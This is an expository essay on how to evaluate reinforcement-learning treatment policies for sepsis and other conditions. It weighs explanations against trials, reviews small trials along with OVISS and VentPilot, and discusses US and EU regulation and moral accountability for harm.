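London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London adds that medical explanations are often wrong, and that treatments with a convincing mechanism have turned out to be useless or harmful. A hospital should therefore care more about how reliably a program does a particular job than about how it works.

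Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept that current explanation methods can help developers find faults or describe a model's general behaviour, but argue that they are too unreliable to justify a decision about one patient. They also fear that a plausible explanation will make doctors less careful. They recommend thorough testing instead, and warn against making explanations a condition of use.

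Vasopressin, a hormone that tightens the blood vessels, illustrates London's point about mechanisms. Doctors add it when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough. They can easily check this reason for giving it, because the pressure rises and the patient needs less norepinephrine. But *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies for doctors, cites pooled trials in which drugs of this type changed the risk of death by a factor of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. It is therefore still unclear whether the drugs save any lives.

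Both papers are mainly about diagnosis, and the case for trials is harder to apply to treatment policies. Later test results can't show whether a treatment policy was right, and off-policy evaluation has rated random doses above doctors' decisions. If the hospital accepts a policy without reasons for its decisions, it needs evidence from patients treated under that policy.

### What a trial leaves open about one patient

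Suppose a trial randomly assigns 8,000 patients with sepsis to usual care or to a policy, and a tenth of them have heart failure. The results are invented.

| Patients | Number in each group | Deaths with usual care | Deaths under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With heart failure | 400 | 136 (34%) | 160 (40%) |
| Without heart failure | 3,600 | 864 (24%) | 720 (20%) |
| All | 4,000 | 1,000 (25%) | 880 (22%) |

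The policy prevents 120 deaths, and chance is very unlikely to explain that. A hospital that had to choose between using it for everyone and using it for no one should use it. But a doctor treating someone with heart failure might do harm by following it. The trial can't show whether it harms these patients, because with groups of 400, a difference at least as large as the one between 34% and 40% would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

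Drug trials also report averages, so relying on an average can't be a decisive objection to using a policy. But everyone in a drug trial gets roughly the same treatment. Under a policy like the AI Clinician, patients may get any of 25 pairs of doses, and the pair can change every four hours. A trial could show that following the policy is better on average even if its advice is dangerous in 50 of its 750 states.

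A reason could help the doctor find the exceptions, and it might not have to be a full explanation. For example, a doctor who knows that the policy's inputs don't include heart failure has grounds to reduce a large fluid dose for a patient who has it. A list of inputs is much easier to supply than a faithful account of how a neural network chose the dose, and doctors can use it without having to trust an explanation method.

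Letting doctors override the policy helps only if they do so in the right cases. In experiments, doctors stopped most of the extreme doses but often followed wrong advice that looked plausible. A trial in which doctors may override the policy tests the doctors and the policy together. Zhao notes that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so the resulting joint policy differs from the one the developers trained. Results from a trial that gave doctors an hour to consider each dose may not hold in a hospital where they have a minute.

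### When practice or patients change

How well a learned policy works depends partly on how staff record treatment and on what they usually do before the policy gives its advice, whereas aspirin works the same way whatever software the hospital uses. Zhao warns that a policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different documentation or staffing.

Suppose a policy learned from patients who usually received three litres of fluid before norepinephrine. The hospital then starts giving norepinephrine earlier, after less fluid. A patient on a low dose used to be someone whose blood pressure had stayed low despite plenty of fluid, but may now be someone who has had hardly any. If the state doesn't include total fluid, the policy will treat these patients alike.

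The policy itself can also cause such a change. If it recommends giving vasopressors much earlier and doctors comply, patients will reach combinations of measurements and treatments that were rare in the training data. Zhao therefore treats how far a policy departs from past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment is untested.

Counting deaths is a slow way to notice that a policy has started to fail. A hospital that treats 400 patients with sepsis a year, with 22.5% mortality, expects 90 deaths, but chance will often change that number by eight or more. If a faulty policy caused 12 extra deaths, the hospital might see nothing unusual that year. Zhao recommends also monitoring which treatments the policy recommends, how often doctors override it, and whether data quality has changed. If recommended vasopressor doses suddenly doubled, the change would be visible within days.

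A trial tests one trained version of a policy. Retraining can change the policy's advice, even if only the random seed is different, so a hospital that installs an update needs some reason to believe that the trial's result still applies. Comparing the two versions' recommendations on the same charts would show where they differ, but not which version is better for those patients.

Trials are still just as necessary. The reasons given for a policy's decisions can also go out of date, and a doctor who knows exactly how a policy works may still not know whether it helps patients. But a trial result for a policy needs to be rechecked more often than one for a drug.

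### The trials so far

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested a policy prospectively on patients. Two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records.

None of the three trials involved sepsis or intensive care. Wang, Liu and colleagues adjusted insulin doses for hospital patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). Gao, Feng and colleagues controlled implants that send electrical pulses into the brain (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023). Fan, Huang and colleagues used an app to plan exercises, drinking and toilet visits for men who leaked urine after prostate surgery (*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy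 Incontinence*, 2026).

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Supervision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16, for up to 5 days | The same patients' first 24 hours of treatment | A doctor confirmed doses twice a day | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre |
| Gao and colleagues | 4, in sessions of 5–20 minutes | The same patients with constant stimulation | Clinical experts supervised closely | 20–55% less energy, with mostly similar symptoms |
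| Fan and colleagues | 16, for 3 months | The same patients before they used the app | Clinicians reviewed uncertain recommendations | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

The three trials included 36 patients in total, and none randomly assigned patients to a policy or to usual care.

Wang and colleagues prepared their trial more thoroughly than most. They trained the policy on data from 12,981 patients, partly to imitate doctors' doses and partly to improve glucose levels in a learned model of the patient. They then measured how far its doses and those of 15 doctors differed from an expert panel's doses in 40 past cases. The average difference was 1.18 units of insulin for the policy, 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. During the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the policy's recommendations. The share of time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% on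 the first day to 86% on the last, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

These patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so it would probably have fallen without the policy too. When planning the trial, the team estimated that doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol per litre, from a starting level of 11. It fell by the same amount under the policy. The trial showed that a supervised policy could run on a ward for a few days without serious harm, but gave no evidence that it was better than the doctors.

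Gao and colleagues had a better comparison. Standard implants stimulate the brain at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects. The learned policies changed the strength every two seconds, based on a brain signal linked to the symptoms. Patients came in about once a month and tried two to four policies a day, with a session of constant stimulation between them. Tremor, hand speed and patients' ratings mostly didn't differ significantly from those under constant stimulation. Four patients are too few to show that the treatments were equally good, but the policies used significantly less energy for every patient.

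Their situation was also far easier than a hospital's. The policy could never exceed the strength that clinicians had already chosen, so the team could safely collect its early data by varying the strength at random above a minimum. Random choices can't depend on how ill a patient looks, which removes the main source of hidden confounding. Unlike researchers working from the sepsis charts, the team could also estimate how well new policies would do, test the most promising ones at the next visit, and compare the estimates with the results.

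Fan and colleagues call their results exploratory. Incontinence after prostate surgery often improves within 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would probably have recovered without the app. The recommendations were mild, such as 15 more minutes of exercise, and the program kept them within preset limits.

### A randomised trial of insulin advice

A larger trial is an example of the stronger evidence that could support unexplained advice. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, a program recommended insulin doses for 75 of them, and doctors reviewed its advice each morning. Senior specialists chose the doses for the other 74. The team describes the program as AI-based, not as reinforcement learning, so the trial is evidence about computer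 dosing advice in general.

Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the program and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The team had decided beforehand to count the program as no worse than the specialists if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar.

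Doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so their corrections of bad doses explain little of the result. A hospital with similar patients could therefore rely on the result without knowing how the program chose each dose. The trial excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery, so its result doesn't support using the program for them.

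Insulin is a favourable case because its effect shows up within hours. Staff measured glucose before each meal and at bedtime, so a doctor who didn't understand a dose could still see whether it had worked and change the next one. The AI Clinician aims to improve 90-day survival, which is known too late to guide the next dose. A trial that measures survival must also be much larger. Researchers would need about 13,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20.5%.

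### What OVISS established about vasopressin

Developers who can't run a trial can still get much stronger evidence from old records than the early sepsis studies did. For example, OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in 2025, addressed only when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. Every hour, the policy either started the drug or waited.

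*OVISS*, a detailed review on The Bottom Line, a website for intensive care doctors, describes the method and its weaknesses. The review's author, Hrishee Vaidya, is also one of Frost's co-authors. The OVISS team trained the policy on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,845 others, including patients from three outside datasets. Among patients given vasopressin, those whose doctors started it when the policy would have done so had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

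The policy usually started vasopressin earlier than the doctors did:

| When vasopressin started | Policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| SOFA score | 7 | 9 |
| Lactate (mmol per litre) | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Time since shock began | 4 hours | 5 hours |

A yes-or-no decision about one drug is much easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 pairs of doses, and the association held up in a large group of patients whose data weren't used to train the policy. The researchers also added variables designed to produce a false finding, and the model didn't produce one. But the E-value was only 1.46, which means that a hidden factor linked to both timely vasopressin and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole result. For example, an attentive clinical team might start vasopressin promptly and also find the source of the infection sooner.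 In Rhee's stroke study, the E-value was about 18, but the apparent gain still disappeared when severity was removed from the reward.

OVISS was also sensitive to how its reward was weighted. The policy earned 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 for a death, with small bonuses for improvements in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. When the team gave all the components other than death equal weight, the method no longer found a policy that scored better than the doctors. The Bottom Line adds that, without the bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns the same 24 points as one who dies after 44 hours.

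*ABC'S of AI* advises caution because the apparent effect is larger than trials of vasopressin would suggest. If 30% of patients die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.86, just outside the trials' interval of 0.87 to 1.04. But the trials compared patients who did and didn't get this type of drug, while OVISS compared patients who got it at different times. The guide notes that some earlier analyses also suggest that timing matters, so OVISS may have found an effect that the trials could not.

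OVISS may be most useful for suggesting that doctors start vasopressin too late, a hypothesis they can understand without the policy. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still describes the best time to start it as uncertain. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial that bears on this question. The trial assigns whole hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy when a patient's condition calls for it.

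If patients do better with the lower threshold, hospitals can adopt a one-line rule supported by trial evidence. Researchers would still have to compare the OVISS policy with a fixed threshold in a trial to find out whether the policy is better. It outperformed simple thresholds for blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose in the old records, but the same hidden factors could have favoured it there.

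### VentPilot and the patients who were easier to treat

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, appeared in October 2026. Its developers, from hospitals in South Korea and the United States, trained it on data from 3,002 patients and incorporated intensive care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, examines the result in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

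Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had more days without a ventilator. The difference was 5.0 days among 283 patients at the Seoul hospital and 3.1 days among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation, a separate analysis, also favoured the system, but it estimated reward rather than days without a ventilator.

Five days off a ventilator would be a very large benefit, but Bihorac objects that doctors may agree with the system more often when a patient is easy to manage. An invented example with 200 patients shows how large an apparent benefit this could create even if the settings made no difference.

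| Patients | Treated as recommended | Treated differently | Days without a ventilator, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Getting worse | 40 | 60 | 8 |

Patients treated as recommended average five more days without a ventilator than the others (16 versus 11), even though the recommendations helped nobody.

The VentPilot team weighted the patients to adjust for measured differences, so the example applies only to differences that the records don't capture, such as how hard someone is struggling to breathe. Nobody knows how much of the 5.0 days those differences explain. The study shows that the association exists at a hospital on another continent. This makes a fault peculiar to the Seoul data less likely, but doesn't rule out an error common to both hospitals. The developers call for further clinical evaluation.

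Zhao describes the steps between a study like this and routine use. After testing on outside records, a hospital can run the system silently, so that it makes recommendations for current patients but no doctor sees them. This would reveal missing data, late laboratory results and impossible settings without putting anyone at risk, but not whether patients benefit, because their treatment doesn't change. To find that out, the hospital would next have to let some doctors use the advice under supervision, and then run a controlled trial.

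### The American rule on independent review

American law gives developers a strong incentive to supply reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring or diagnostic equipment.
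- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its method works, and how they tested it. They should also point out missing or unusual data for the patient. This information falls short of a faithful explanation of each dose. A developer could accurately describe a neural network's training data and test results, and the doctor still might not know why the network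 recommended 0.2 µg of norepinephrine instead of 0.1.

The FDA is stricter about software for time-critical decisions because it reasons that a doctor who must act at once has no time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to accept it. Such software therefore generally remains a device, however well its developers document it. A policy for septic shock would almost certainly be a device for this reason. It might also fail the first condition if it analyses a series of readings from a bedside monitor. A policy that advises once a day on diuretics has a better chance of meeting all four conditions.

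Software that fails a condition can still be sold legally if the developer satisfies the FDA's requirements for devices, which depend on the risk. For a high-risk device, the developer must usually submit clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. The American system thus lets a reviewable basis replace the FDA's review, but it doesn't automatically require a randomised trial when that basis is missing.

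This arrangement could reward unfaithful explanations. A developer who adds a fluent rationale might argue that doctors can review the basis of the advice, even if a language model wrote the rationale without access to the policy's calculations.

### The European rules on transparency and oversight

The European Union's medical device rules cover software that informs treatment decisions, even if the software gives good reasons for its recommendations. The rules put this software in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death. Manufacturers of devices in that class generally have to carry out a clinical investigation, though it need not be randomised, and an independent body has to assess the device.

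The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds further duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if it needs such an independent assessment, and a sepsis policy would. Three parts of the act bear on whether anyone can check its advice:

| Article | Who it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Developers | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions on accuracy, limits and known risks |
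| 14, human oversight | Developers and users | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it |
| 86, right to explanation | People affected by a decision | They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were |

Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" but does not specify a method. Developers must provide information that helps explain the output where applicable, which leaves room for dispute. One developer might supply a readable decision tree, and another a ranking of measurements that has never been tested for faithfulness. The act does not settle whether the ranking would be enough.

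Article 14 is more relevant to bedside practice because it mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. But an override button does little to serve the article's purpose if doctors can't tell when to press it. A hospital could test whether they can before approval by giving its doctors a mixture of good and bad recommendations and counting how many of each they override.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably doesn't extend to patients treated under a sepsis policy. It applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, which doesn't include choosing a vasopressor dose.

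The act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The high-risk duties on AI in medical devices were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. On either timetable, the developer of a treatment policy must already follow the medical device rules but not yet Articles 13 and 14.

### Who answers for harm

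Neither set of rules determines who is to blame when a patient is harmed. Habli and colleagues examine this as a moral question, not one of legal liability. Someone can be morally accountable without being legally liable, and vice versa.

Suppose a doctor follows the AI Clinician's advice to give more fluid, and the patient's lungs fill with it. Habli and colleagues adopt the view that a lack of control or understanding is no excuse if it results from recklessness or negligence. The doctor can be expected to notice swollen legs and crackling lungs, and would have no good excuse for ignoring them. If nothing at the bedside suggested too much fluid, it is much harder to say what the doctor did wrong.

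Suppose the doctor overrides the advice and the patient dies. The doctor controlled this decision and can explain it, so they meet the conditions for accountability more fully than if they had followed the advice. They may also have had a good reason to override it. Habli and colleagues give the example of a wildly abnormal blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a sampling error but the program might treat as accurate. The AI Clinician also does not use the patient's previous states, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that most doctors would avoid.

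Trial evidence would change how we judge a doctor who overrides a policy. While the policy is supported only by retrospective evidence, the doctor needs little justification for overriding it. If a large trial showed that the policy saves lives, a doctor who often overrode it without a specific reason would be withholding an effective treatment. But doctors would still be unable to check individual doses, so they could be blamed for following a bad one or for rejecting a good one. They might then choose whichever course is easier to defend.

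Habli and colleagues argue that developers and safety engineers should share accountability. Developers chose the reward and the variables, and doctors can't change them. Hospitals also affect the decision, because a doctor with too many patients has less time to question a recommendation. But the developers have never met the patient, and the safety engineers can't foresee every situation in which doctors will use the program. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for accountability, and that our idea of accountability needs to change.

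They propose agreeing, before a system is used, on how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable and in what setting, then updating the safety case as evidence comes in from real use. They don't offer a formula for dividing the blame. For a sepsis policy, a hospital could specify which doses need a second doctor's approval, who can switch the system off, and who investigates a death after disputed advice. It would also have to keep each recommendation with the data behind it and the doctor's reason for accepting or changing it. Without that record, an investigator would know what the doctor did but not why, which was also the problem for the researchers who tried to learn from the old charts.
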